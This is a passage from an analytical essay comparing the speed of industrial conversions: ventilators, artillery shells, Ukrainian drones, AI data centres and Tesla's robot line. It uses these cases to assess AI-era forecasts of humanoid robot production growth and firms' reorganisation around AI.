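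| AI data centre (xAI, Memphis) | None | 100,000 chips | 2024 | 100,000 chips after 122 days | Electricity | Private investors |

### Ventilators

In March 2020 American hospitals feared running out of ventilators, and carmakers offered to help. General Motors partnered with Ventec, a small firm near Seattle. On 27 March President Trump told officials to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other work. By then General Motors was already preparing an electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana, for the work. It shipped the first ventilators in mid-April, four weeks after announcing the partnership, and completed its federal order on time.

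Ford and GE Healthcare chose a simpler ventilator from Airon, a Florida firm that had been making three a day. They built 50,000 at a Ford parts plant near Willow Run and finished at the end of August, after the contract's mid-July deadline.

These are the shortest lags of any conversion so far, but the task was one of the easiest. A ventilator has hundreds of parts, far fewer than a wartime bomber, and workers could assemble it at benches without huge presses or jigs. Both designs already existed. The pandemic had shut the car plants, so the firms had idle workers and didn't have to give up car sales. The government agreed to buy every machine, for $489 million from General Motors and $336 million from Ford and GE.

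Even so, most of the ventilators arrived after the first wave of the pandemic had peaked in April. The feared shortage did not occur, and many of the ventilators went into the national stockpile.

### American shells

A 155-millimetre shell, the standard size for Western heavy artillery, is a hollow steel body that one factory forges and machines and another fills with explosive. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the US Army set out to raise output of these shells sevenfold. Altman (2026) reports in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* that the Pentagon's inspector general found output had risen less than threefold by March 2026.

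The Army has given higher figures. A spokesman put output at 40,000 rounds a month in Defense Daily's *Army’s Goal To Build 100,000 155mm Rounds Per Month Delayed To Mid-2026*, and the Army's head of acquisition put it at 56,000 in February 2026, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Some of these figures may measure capacity and others actual output, but all are far below the goal of 100,000 a month.

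Army Times (2026) reports that the inspector general called the steel bodies the limiting factor. Four plants were supposed to make them, and Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives their results.

| Plant | Planned bodies a month | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
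| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |
| Total | 101,000 | about 46,000 |

The plants were therefore making about 10,000 more bodies a month than the Army was finishing as rounds. A shortage of bodies explains most of the shortfall, but something else was probably slowing production too.

The Mesquite plant was the worst failure. The Army gave General Dynamics the contract in November 2022 and spent $469 million on the plant, which opened in May 2024. The company bought equipment designed for an older shell, the M107, and tried to adapt it to the longer and heavier M795. Officials knew this was risky but expected it to be faster than ordering new equipment. By March 2026, 40 months after the contract, the plant had not made one acceptable shell body, whereas Willow Run had reached its peak output in the same time.

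General Dynamics had missed its first milestones within seven months, yet the Army did not order it to stop work until August 2025. The Army paid for the original risky project, but the company has since agreed to put in more of its own money to cover at least part of the cost of fixing it. Bloomberg, as quoted by Altman, put the sum at $200 million and reported that the company would replace the equipment.

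Filling the shells has gone better. The U.S. Army's *US Army, industry partner open new artillery assembly facility* describes a plant in Kansas that will fill 12,000 shells a month, helped by $36 million from the Army. With this and other expansions, the Army expects to be able to fill 140,000 a month by December 2027, but it won't have that many shell bodies. The three working plants will supply 71,000 a month if they all reach their goals. The Army hopes to get another 20,000 from Mesquite and 9,000 from other suppliers, but it doesn't expect that capacity to be ready until December 2028. On that plan, it would reach its 2025 goal of 100,000 a month about three years late, and it would be able to fill 40,000 more shells a month than it had bodies for.

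This kind of imbalance was common in 1942, and today it may affect more than shells. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no overarching plan linking munitions production and funding to its requirements (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon lacks 'overarching plan' for munitions production, watchdog warns*). Pentagon officials also worry that the government's only plant making barrels for the howitzers that fire the shells can't keep up (Peck, 2026, *US Army seeks manufacturers for 155mm howitzer barrels amid boost in demand*).

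### European shells

Europe started late but did better. In 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million shells within a year. In May that year the European Commission proposed €500 million to expand production (*Defence*, 2023). By the end of March 2024 the EU had supplied half of the shells, according to SCEEUS, a Swedish research centre.

In August 2025 Mark Rutte, the head of NATO, said that European capacity was six times what it had been two years earlier and would reach two million shells a year by December (Ukrinform, *Europe boosts ammunition output sixfold*). That implies a starting capacity of at most about 330,000. In February 2026 the EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, said that Europe was making more than two million a year (Interfax-Ukraine, *Europe actively scales up 155mm shell production, continues supplies to Ukraine*, 2026). Officials tend to use "capacity"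 and "production" loosely, so actual deliveries may be lower. Even if they were much lower, Europe expanded faster than the United States.

Rheinmetall, the German arms maker, supplied much of the growth. It broke ground on a new plant at Unterlüß in February 2024 and began test production about 15 months later, Janes reports. It originally planned to spend €300 million and make 200,000 shells a year (*Shoring up national security preparedness*, Rheinmetall 2024). By the opening in August 2025, it had raised this to almost €500 million and 350,000 shells. Rheinmetall (2025) scheduled up to 25,000 shells for the first year, 140,000 for 2026 and the full rate for 2027. If the plant keeps to that schedule, its adjustment lag will be about three years, close to Willow Run's, though shells are far simpler than bombers and Rheinmetall already knew how to make them.

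Production of explosives and propellants has been harder to expand than production of steel shell bodies. The Commission's first grants were meant to add 4,300 tons of explosives and 10,000 tons of powder a year (Eunews, 2024). In October 2026 it was still trying to relieve the shortage, with €168.2 million for eight more projects (The Brussels Times, *EU invests €168 million to slash weapons manufacturing delays by 90%*, 2026).

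Firms also worried about how long the orders would last. According to the Kyiv Independent, Kubilius warned in December 2024 that manufacturers were unlikely to expand without long-term contracts, which governments were not providing. France placed a long-term order in November 2026, requiring the arms maker KNDS to raise output at one plant from 60,000 shells a year to 150,000 by 2029, according to Großwald's *France Orders KNDS to Raise 155mm Shell Output to 150,000 a Year* (2026).

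Later that month Rheinmetall cut its own plan from 1.5 million shells a year to about a million, as Großwald's *Signal No. 199 · Rheinmetall’s shell plan* (2026) reports. It also lowered its 2030 sales forecast from about €50 billion to €33–37 billion. The German government had cancelled a large frigate order and delayed a combat-vehicle programme, according to Morningstar's *Arms Maker Rheinmetall Slashes Midterm Forecasts After Order Setbacks* (2026). Neither involved shells, but setbacks like these give a company reason to hesitate before building another plant. American aircraft and machine-tool makers hesitated for the same reason in 1940.

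Kubilius put Russia's shell output in 2025 at four million, twice the EU's, according to United24 Media. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's estimate of about seven million includes mortar rounds and rockets. The service says Russia achieved its first increases, in 2022 and 2023, mainly by restarting idle plants, and needed heavy investment to go further. Part of Russia's lead therefore came from having kept old factories, much as Britain drew on earlier preparation in 1940.

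### Drones in Ukraine

Ukraine's small attack drones show how fast output can grow when a product needs little special equipment. In December 2023 President Volodymyr Zelensky promised a million drones for the following year, and Ukrainian industry made about two million. Officials reported that monthly deliveries of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a camera, rose tenfold between January 2024 and January 2025. The defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million of them in 2025.

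A drone of this kind costs a few hundred dollars, and a workshop can assemble it from motors, batteries and circuit boards made for hobbyists and consumer electronics. Hundreds of small firms entered the business. The government helped by dropping import taxes on parts and letting makers earn profits of up to 25%. Designs changed every few months as Russia found ways to jam the drones. Workshops could switch designs cheaply because they had little tooling, but such frequent changes would have been ruinous for a plant like Willow Run.

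But Ukraine mainly expanded the final assembly of drones. Many of the parts came from China, which already made them in huge numbers and could restrict their export. Once Ukrainian firms could build more drones than the state could afford, money became the main limit, and Denmark and other allies began paying the firms directly. A country that had to make its own motors and batteries would probably have needed much longer.

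### Approaches to American carmakers

The American government has again turned to carmakers for weapons. By July 2026 it was in talks about using some of their capacity for missile parts, according to *Your Local Ford Or GM Factory Could Soon Be Making Missile Parts* (Williams, 2026). *Pentagon reportedly in talks with GM, Ford* (Betz, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in November the Pentagon was in preliminary talks with General Motors, Ford and the parts maker Magna about components for military drones, and that profit margins were an obstacle. The companies had signed no deal by 25 November, and neither carmaker would assemble complete drones, according to *Uncle Sam Wants GM And Ford To Build Drones* (Chilton, 2026).

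So far this is much less than a conversion. Making parts may still be a sensible role for carmakers, which did far better with aircraft engines in the 1940s than with whole aircraft.

The companies can also refuse the deals under discussion. The Defense Production Act would let the government require them to put its orders first, as it did with General Motors in 2020, and fund new capacity through loans, grants and promises to buy. In March 2025 Trump ordered officials to use the Act to fund capacity for minerals. A carmaker under a compulsory order would have less room to bargain over margins, but it would still need tools and trained workers for an unfamiliar product.

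### Data centres

An AI data centre is a building full of specialised chips, with the equipment to power and cool them. Most large ones take a year or more to build. In 2024, however, Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in a disused appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days, and doubled the number in another 92. Using an existing building saved xAI a lot of construction, so the project was closer to a conversion than to a new plant.

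The local grid could not supply the site in time, so xAI ran the chips on trailer-mounted gas turbines while it waited for a larger connection. This did not shorten the wait for anyone else who needed grid power. Residents and environmental groups objected to the pollution and to xAI running turbines without permits.

In 2024 Dominion, the utility that serves northern Virginia's cluster of data centres, warned that large new sites might wait up to seven years for power. A rich customer can pay for its own substation, but it often can't get neighbours to accept a new transmission line or a regulator to approve one sooner.

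Money has not removed the queues for electrical equipment either. Buyers of large power transformers waited about a year in 2021 and well over two years in 2025. Those who ordered large gas turbines in 2025 often faced delivery dates near the end of the decade. Paying to reserve a place helped one buyer at the expense of another. The turbine makers are adding capacity cautiously because they expanded for a boom around 2000 and then lost most of their orders.

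Spending has been more effective at expanding production of advanced chips. In 2024 TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of them, roughly doubled its capacity for packaging, a scarce step that joins processors to fast memory. It planned to double that capacity again in 2025. It could expand this quickly partly by fitting out existing buildings. Building a new chip factory takes much longer. TSMC began building its first in Arizona in 2021 and did not reach volume production there until late 2024, despite government support and waiting customers.

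| Wait | Typical length | Effect of money |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Months to about two years | Large |
| Grid connection | Up to seven years | Small, though on-site power can avoid the wait |
| Large gas turbines | Three to five years | Mostly moves buyers up the queue; new capacity comes later |
| Large transformers | Two to three years | Mostly the same |
| Advanced chips | Months for packaging equipment, over three years for a new factory | Large for packaging, smaller for factories |

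### State and commercial pressure

The difference in results between these cases owes more to the technical task than to who was paying, so they don't show that states are generally better or worse than markets at expanding industry quickly. Under commercial pressure, xAI built its Memphis site faster than the Army built anything for its shells. xAI and General Dynamics each took a shortcut to save time, but xAI was installing chips that Nvidia already made in volume, while General Dynamics was trying to make old machines do a new job.

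The fast cases (General Motors, the Ukrainian workshops and xAI) all relied on finished designs and on parts that somebody else already knew how to make, as the Chester bomber plant had in 1939. Progress was slower where the country needed more explosives, forgings, turbines or other goods from the start of the supply chain.

A state that commits itself for long enough has an advantage when suppliers hold back because demand may not last. The Pentagon has begun to do this for missiles. *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes commitments of up to seven years supporting plans by the arms maker RTX to make more than 1,000 Tomahawk missiles a year. Technology companies can also sign long contracts and pay in advance, but a turbine maker has to consider whether they will still want the power in ten years,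 and the companies themselves may not know.

### What the cases leave out

The choice of cases affects the conclusion. Ventilators and the Memphis data centre are well known because they went unusually fast, and Mesquite is well known because it went so badly. Wilkes-Barre met its goal and got little attention. Projects that companies dropped before announcing them don't appear, which probably makes rapid expansion look easier than it is. Whether a case counts as a success also depends on the target, and the Army's record would count as one if it had promised 35,000 shells a month.

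None of these cases involved total mobilisation. The United States spent about 3% of GDP on defence in these years, compared with nearly 40% in 1944, and did not halt car production to free steel and machinists for making shells. Ukraine came closest, but it relied on foreign money and parts. The shell programme is therefore good evidence of what a rich country does when it wants more weapons without giving up much else, but poor evidence of what it could produce under total mobilisation.

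Total mobilisation could have supplied the shell programme with machinists for Scranton and money for explosives plants, but it couldn't have made the Mesquite presses suit a shell they were not designed for. A fully mobilised government would probably have ordered several plants like Mesquite at once, as the Maritime Commission did with shipyards, so one failure would have mattered much less.

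## From car factories to robot factories: the arithmetic in AI forecasts

If AI became good enough to control a robot that could do most manual jobs, companies could copy the software within days, but someone would still have to build the robots. Forecasters who expect robot production to grow quickly often point to the car industry, which already makes a huge weight of complicated machinery every year and rapidly switched to other products during the Second World War.

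### A billion robots a year

In January 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimated how many humanoid robots the world's car plants could make if they stopped making cars. His precedent is the wartime switch from cars to planes and tanks. The calculation goes by weight:

90 million cars × 1,500 kg = 135 billion kg a year

135 billion kg × 50% = 67.5 billion kg

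67.5 billion kg ÷ 80 kg per robot ≈ 840 million robots a year

The 50% allows for losses in conversion. Todd rounds the result to a billion and suggests that the industry could reach that output in under five years, starting from perhaps 10,000 humanoids a year. This estimate depends almost entirely on converting car plants. Without them, he expects a much longer wait, since even doubling output every year would take 17 years.

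Todd credits the idea to the researcher Carl Shulman, who said much less about the war. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Shulman said that American conversion "took place over several years" and greatly raised military production, and that it did so without superhuman intelligence. He did not derive a growth rate or deadline from it. He also calculated that the car industry's annual output, by mass, would be enough for a billion human-sized robots, but noted that high-end robots are worth somewhat more per kilogram than cars.

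Shulman's claim that an industry can switch products within a few years is well supported. But he attributes the wartime rise to converting existing industry, whereas carmakers in October 1941 expected to do most of their defence work in new plants. A forecaster who counts on reusing car factories should also allow for a lot of new construction.

Todd's robots also have to be cheap enough to sell. He assumes that each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%, as happened with solar panels, so a thousandfold increase would take a robot from $100,000 to about $10,000. The unit costs of American weapons fell by only about 4% per doubling of experience, after accounting for the time trend. At that rate, the robot would cost about $66,000. If it worked continuously for three years, as Todd assumes, that would be about $2.50 an hour before maintenance, electricity and computing. This is several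 times his estimate but still far below wages in rich countries. If the robots really could replace workers, people would probably buy them even if costs fell this slowly.

### Growth in the war and in the forecast

The wartime growth rate was much lower than Todd's forecast requires. American aircraft output by weight rose 64-fold between 1939 and 1944, which is six doublings in 60 months, or one every 10 months. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion is a 100,000-fold rise, or 16.6 doublings. To do that in 60 months, output would have to double every 3.6 months. At the wartime pace, it would take nearly 14 years.

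Todd conceded much of this in *Once robots can do physical jobs*, the online discussion of his post. One reader guessed that combat aircraft production had grown tenfold in a year or two before slowing, and imagined robots multiplying tenfold every year for five years. Todd answered that this "sounds like a lot" and that wartime industry hadn't quite achieved it. In fact it fell far short, since 64-fold growth over five years averages 2.3-fold a year.

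Production of some wartime goods grew faster than aircraft production as a whole. Denain and Rivière (2026) collected yearly growth rates for several of these goods in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI. The doubling times in the table follow from those rates.

| Product | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Robots in Todd's forecast | 10-fold | 3.6 months |
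| American synthetic rubber | 4.65-fold | 5.4 months |
| American tanks | 4.47-fold | 5.6 months |
| American fighters | 2.8-fold | 8.1 months |
| American aircraft, by weight | 2.3-fold | 10 months |
| Soviet tanks | 1.91-fold | 13 months |

None of the wartime products grew as fast as Todd's robots would have to. Ukraine's deliveries of small attack drones rose tenfold in one year, but its workshops could import many of the parts. Todd's forecast requires tenfold growth five years in a row, and by the end robot makers would need many parts in larger quantities than the world produces.

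### Where robot production stands

Humanoid production has grown since Todd wrote, but there is no exact count. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates for the first half of 2026 ranging from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese firms alone. One of them, from the market research firm Counterpoint, is just over 22,000, close to 300% more than a year earlier. Another firm, IDC, counted nearly 25,000 and growth of 432%, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). Counterpoint then counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). That is an annual rate of about 64,000.

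Growth of 300% in a year is a fourfold rise, or a doubling every six months, so humanoid production is growing faster than wartime aircraft production did, without an emergency. Going from 64,000 a year to a billion would take 13.9 doublings, or about seven years at the present pace and between eleven and twelve at the wartime aircraft pace. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, who doubts that robots will spread quickly, allows 10 to 20 years between a working prototype and 100 million or a billion affordable robots. The timeline at the wartime aircraft pace is closer to this forecast than to Todd's.

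The present pace may not last either. Denain and Rivière call it anomalous because it starts from a small number and because most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. Parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter of 2026. A robot that entertains visitors doesn't have to be as reliable as one that replaces a machinist, so these sales are weak evidence of how many robots factories would buy. Four-legged robots may be a better guide, since companies use them for inspection and security work. The industry made about 81,000 of them in 2025, and output was doubling every 10 months, the same rate as wartime aircraft production.

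### Weight, floor space and parts

Todd assumes that a kilogram of robot is about as hard to make as two kilograms of car. Someone making the same kind of calculation in 1940 would have treated a kilogram of aircraft engine as interchangeable with a kilogram of car engine, but Ford's existing machine tools met only about a tenth of its needs for aircraft engines.

Readers of Todd's post objected that a humanoid has far more joints and motors per kilogram than a car, so its parts need more machining. He accepted that he should have allowed another factor of two, which would reduce his total to about 420 million, but said this hardly matters in an estimate meant to be right only to the nearest power of ten.

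Estimating output from floor space leads to a larger correction. Denain and Rivière estimate that a car factory makes about 0.1 vehicles a year per square foot, and that a humanoid factory could make about 0.09 robots. At those rates, the floor space that now produces 90 million cars a year would produce about 80 million robots, a tenth of Todd's number. The robot figure is shaky because it comes from one small American plant, Agility's RoboFab, and assumes that the plant will reach 60% of its target of 10,000 robots a year, when it was making only 150 to 500. Better layouts might eventually allow much more production in the same space, but nobody has yet shown this.

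Parts are a tighter limit. Denain and Rivière also estimated how many humanoids robot makers could build if they took the world's entire current output of each part.

| Basis of the estimate | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|
| Weight of cars (Todd) | about 840 million |
| Floor space of car plants | about 80 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |

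A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint that slows the motor's rotation and increases its turning force, so a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, six of them of the planetary type. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, which gives the ceiling of 500,000 humanoids a year. Robots with dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers in total. Each hand of Tesla's latest humanoid has roughly 50 actuators, but robots doing simple warehouse work could use grippers instead.

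These ceilings are not permanent. The estimates of current production may be too low, since public data on these parts are poor. Firms can also build more reducer factories. Reducers need accuracy to within micrometres but no clean rooms, so they are much easier to make than chips. Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand suddenly soared, but a billion robots a year would require a 2,000-fold increase.

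Wartime carmakers did better with machined metal products, such as aircraft engines, than with whole aircraft. This is somewhat encouraging, and suggests that the car industry's gear and transmission suppliers may be more useful to robot makers than its assembly plants. But a robot maker with plenty of aluminium and no reducers couldn't finish its robots, just as wartime shipyards with steel but no valves couldn't finish their ships.

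Other components look less worrying. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year and 31 billion of the tiny sensors that detect motion and pressure, far more than a few million robots would use. Todd passed on a suggestion that the batteries for a billion robots would take ten times the world's current lithium production. That seems too high if each robot has a modest battery. Denain and Rivière put world battery output at 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which is 2 kilowatt-hours for each of a billion robots. A robot using 0.3 kilowatts, as Todd assumes, could work for nearly seven hours on that charge. But supplying a billion robots would take all the batteries the world makes in a year, including those for phones and electric cars.

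Denain and Rivière also estimated how many humanoid robots could be built if demand soared at the end of 2027. From past emergencies, they concluded that such a shock multiplies an industry's yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2, which gave them 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. The range of multipliers leaves out two of their own cases, synthetic rubber, where the effect was much larger, and drones, where it was smaller. They then lowered the forecast to allow for the time needed to build factories and expand the supply of reducers. They consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, while anything above 15 million would require things to go unusually well. They assume that people run the factories without help from superintelligent AI or the robots themselves.

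Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 construction workers to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them. That is a large programme but much smaller than the wartime one, which raised employment in American shipyards alone to 1.72 million. At the same output per factory, making a billion robots a year would take about 2,000 factories.

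### A car line in California

Tesla has begun this kind of conversion. In late January 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that the company would stop making two of its older cars at Fremont, California, and use the space to build its Optimus humanoid robot. The last of the cars left the line in early May, according to 财联社's *马斯克发布大合照* (2026). Workers cleared the old line in 46 days, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *特斯拉46天火速拆除Model S/X產線 弗里蒙特工廠全面轉型迎接Optimus機器人生產* (2026).

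By October Tesla had installed most of a line designed for a million robots a year and had started early production. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that Musk expected to need "a year, maybe longer" to reach the full rate. If he is right, the adjustment lag will be at least 21 months from the announcement, slightly longer than Chrysler needed for its tank arsenal and about half as long as Ford needed at Willow Run. But Musk is predicting the success of a product he sells, and Shulman and others have noted that his products tend to arrive later than promised.

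So far Tesla has mainly reused the building. It stripped out the car machinery, bought a new line from Germany and added dozens of smaller lines for actuators, batteries and other components. Optimus has about 10,000 unique parts, and Musk warned in July that early output would be very slow because everything about making the robot was new and quite unlike making cars. As at Willow Run, increasing production will probably take longer than clearing the floor and producing the first units.

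Converting a car plant may still save a lot of time in America. Denain and Rivière estimate that retooling one there takes 6 to 10 months, while a new factory takes two years or more. In China, builders can finish a new factory in 6 to 9 months if they hurry, so conversion saves little. China already makes most of the world's humanoid robots, so the wartime precedent may matter least where production is most likely to grow.

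### Robots that build factories

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent at the end of 2027 and then directs what they describe as a faster version of wartime conversion. The American and Chinese governments set up special economic zones and waive most regulations there. AI managers instruct human workers through phones and smart glasses. Converted factories make robots, which help to build better factories, and by the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. When they published the scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for such AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

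How ambitious a million robots a month is depends on what counts as a robot. The world already made about 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners, and 16 million drones in 2025. If the scenario's robots were all humanoids, output would have to rise from the roughly 200,000 a year that Denain and Rivière project for the end of 2027 to 12 million a year by the end of 2028. Output would have to double every two months, five times as fast as wartime aircraft output did.

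*AI 2027* supports its growth rates partly by observing that a car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, which suggests that a fully automated economy might reproduce itself in about that time. But a car factory doesn't make its own presses or buildings, and it buys steel, chips and thousands of finished parts. The comparison leaves out the weight of the steel mills, chip plants, mines and power stations that the economy would also have to copy. Car factories are therefore weak evidence for a doubling time of a year, although the true figure could be that short.

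Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reach a similar figure in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They estimate that with today's physical technology, and with AI doing all the thinking, robots and the factories that make them could at first double about once a year. This estimate allows for the extra cost of building factories faster than usual. For example, if robots and factories working at a normal pace could produce equipment worth as much as themselves in eight months, but rushing made each new factory and robot 50% more expensive, doubling would take twelve months.

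The war gives only a rough idea of how large that penalty should be. Field estimates that total factor productivity in American manufacturing fell by 3.7% a year from 1941 to 1944, so by 1944 each unit of output took about 12% more labour and capital. In the example, a penalty of that size would lengthen the doubling time from eight months to about nine. But new plants did worse than this average at first. In the main Liberty yards, the first ten ships took about twice as many hours as ships 91 to 100. In an economy that doubled every year, half the factories would always be in their first year.

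Shulman's penalty has a different cause. A company normally spreads the cost of a factory over about ten years of production. An economy that wants to double within a year has to build a complete second set of factories in that year, so the whole cost falls on a single year's output, and capital costs rise about tenfold. Shulman thinks mass production, better designs and free AI labour could lower costs enough to offset this, bringing the doubling time to less than a year and later to a few months. The wartime cost data give little reason to expect such large, rapid savings from experience alone, though they can't show the effect of AI engineers.

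Wartime growth isn't direct evidence for any of these doubling times, because aircraft plants did not reproduce themselves. They grew by taking aluminium, machine tools and workers from the rest of the economy. Robot makers could do the same for a while, which is why *AI 2027* forecasts that the zones will grow faster when they trade with the ordinary economy. Once robot makers outgrew their suppliers, they would have to expand mining, metals and power as well. Davidson and MacAskill discuss this later stage in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, considering a case for doubling times of about a week and the limits from natural resources.

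### Whether wartime speed is a minimum

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied to Todd that estimates based on the war are too cautious. He argued that if superintelligence is involved at every stage, the expansion should go at least about five times as fast as humans could manage. At five times the wartime aircraft pace, production would double every two months, and humanoid robot output would rise from today's 64,000 a year to a billion a year in a little over two years. Todd guesses that superintelligence would make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than any in history.

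A reply in the same discussion gives two reasons to expect this. AI could study the records of every carmaker and robotics firm, so it would need less practice than people. SpaceX also seems to move about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin under the same physical limits, which suggests that most companies are far slower than they have to be.

The war supports part of this argument, because the aircraft firms were short of capable managers. Good AI could have redrawn the B-24 in days and kept track of every part at Castle Bromwich. It might have warned General Dynamics not to buy presses built for a different shell.

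But planning was only part of the delay. Firms also waited months for machine tools, and shipbuilders did not learn that their steel was brittle until hulls cracked. Better AI would shorten such waits by designing simpler tools and running more tests, but it could not immediately supply a million gear-cutting machines. A robot meant to last three years may also have faults that appear only after months of hard use. The comparison with SpaceX relies on one unusually fast company, which builds a small number of rockets, not millions of machines.

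Wartime speed depended on the government as well as on how fast people work. The government banned car production, paid for the plants, bought everything they made and could draw on five million unemployed people. A superintelligent AI working for one company would have none of those powers and could expand more slowly than Chrysler did in 1941, however good its plans were. *AI 2027* avoids this problem by assuming that both governments remove the obstacles to expansion. Kokotajlo's lower bound is reasonable under that assumption, at least until the parts run out, but it is not a minimum for superintelligence in general.

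Shulman thinks governments would have strong reasons to help. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he argues that if the United States restricted this kind of construction, a country such as the United Arab Emirates could permit it and become vastly richer. The fear of falling behind, economically or militarily, would then push others to relax their rules. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might have an advantage for the same reason. Looser rules could shorten the wait for permits and power lines, which data centre developers have been largely unable to do by spending more. But a country that had just begun to allow this construction would still have to import nearly all its reducers, motors and machine tools, probably from China, which might prefer to keep them.

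## Whether pressure would speed up the reorganisation of firms around AI

A bank or a hospital can start using a new AI system without waiting for factories to produce robots. But to gain much from the system, it has to decide which work to hand over, organise its records, retrain staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes. Forecasters who expect a fast AI takeoff because wartime industry changed quickly have to assume that pressure would speed up this work too.

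### The productivity J-curve

Intangible capital is a firm's investment in procedures, training, software and organisation, most of which is missing from its accounts. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) argues that this omission distorts measured productivity whenever a new technology forces firms to reorganise. At first, people spend time building the new organisation and produce less for sale, so productivity seems to fall. Later the new organisation helps them produce more, and productivity seems to rise by more than it has, because the statistics don't count the new organisation as an input.

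Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $200,000 of output a year. It moves ten of them to reorganising the firm around AI for two years, and keeps five of those ten on that work for a third year. Each year of a worker's reorganisation work is worth the $200,000 of output the firm gives up, and each dollar of that work adds 25 cents a year to later output.

| Year | Workers reorganising | Measured output | Unmeasured investment | Measured productivity |
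|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $20.0m | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | $18.0m | $2.0m | 90 |
| 2 | 10 | $18.5m | $2.0m | 92.5 |
| 3 | 5 | $20.0m | $1.0m | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | $21.25m | 0 | 106 |

The firm's measured output falls by 10%, then rises to 6% above where it began. But in year 1 the firm still produces $20 million of output, including $2 million of new procedures that nobody counts. The extra output in year 4 comes from using those procedures. The owners don't recover the $5 million of lost output until year 6.

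For a whole economy, the error in measured growth of total factor productivity (TFP) is

true growth − measured growth = (m − 1) × s × (growth of investment − growth of capital)

Here m is the full value of the investment per dollar of measured investment, including the unmeasured part and the cost of installation, and s is measured investment as a share of output. For example, each dollar of AI software might come with two dollars of unmeasured work, and spending on the software might be 2% of output. If that spending grows by 40% a year and the stock of software by 15%, official figures would understate productivity growth by 2 × 0.02 × 0.25, or one percentage point a year. Once spending grows more slowly than the stock, the figures overstate productivity growth.

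The published version of *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) applies this method to computer hardware and software, and estimates that American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official measure. The method infers unmeasured investment from share prices, because investors pay for assets that accountants miss. Investors also pay for monopoly power, and for hopes that turn out to be wrong, so the correction may be too large. The idea is also hard to apply to AI, because productivity growth would be weak both early in a J-curve and if the technology did little, and the early figures alone can't separate the two.

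### American manufacturers that adopted AI

The firm in the example gets something in return for the output it gives up, but McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, found that much of the early loss at American manufacturers was just disruption. They used Census Bureau surveys of AI use in 2017 and 2021, before large language models were common. The AI inspected products, forecast sales or predicted machine breakdowns, and about 23% of plants used some form of it in 2021.

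McElheran and colleagues found that plants scoring one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use had total factor productivity about 1.3% lower than otherwise similar plants. For businesses whose decision to adopt depended on whether they had people with AI skills, they estimated a loss of about 44%. That is far too large for a typical adopter, and they don't present it as a typical loss. It may be about right for a firm that adopted AI when it was barely ready, which is the sort of firm that pressure would push into adopting.

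The plants' other records also point to real disruption. Half-finished goods piled up, and managers bought robots and cut staff. Older plants did worst, and about half of their loss was associated with abandoning management practices that had been working, such as regular performance reviews and routines for tracing faults to their causes. In an earlier study, workers at one car plant wrote problems on whiteboards so that managers could fix them for every shift. A new system can displace a routine like this even if nobody decides to drop it.

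Early adopters grew faster later. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. This figure somewhat overstates the benefit of adoption because it covers only plants that survived. The length of the initial dip is the most important number for forecasting a takeoff, but McElheran and colleagues can't estimate it because they don't know what year each plant started using AI.

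### AI use and productivity in 2026

American firms are taking up AI quickly, but estimates of how many use it vary widely. The Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they used AI in the past two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% had used it to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 10% had by late 2025. The Bureau then widened the question to any business function, which raised the figure to about 18%. It had reached 24.6% by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) calculates an average of 40.7% over the latest six surveys for firms with at least 250 employees.

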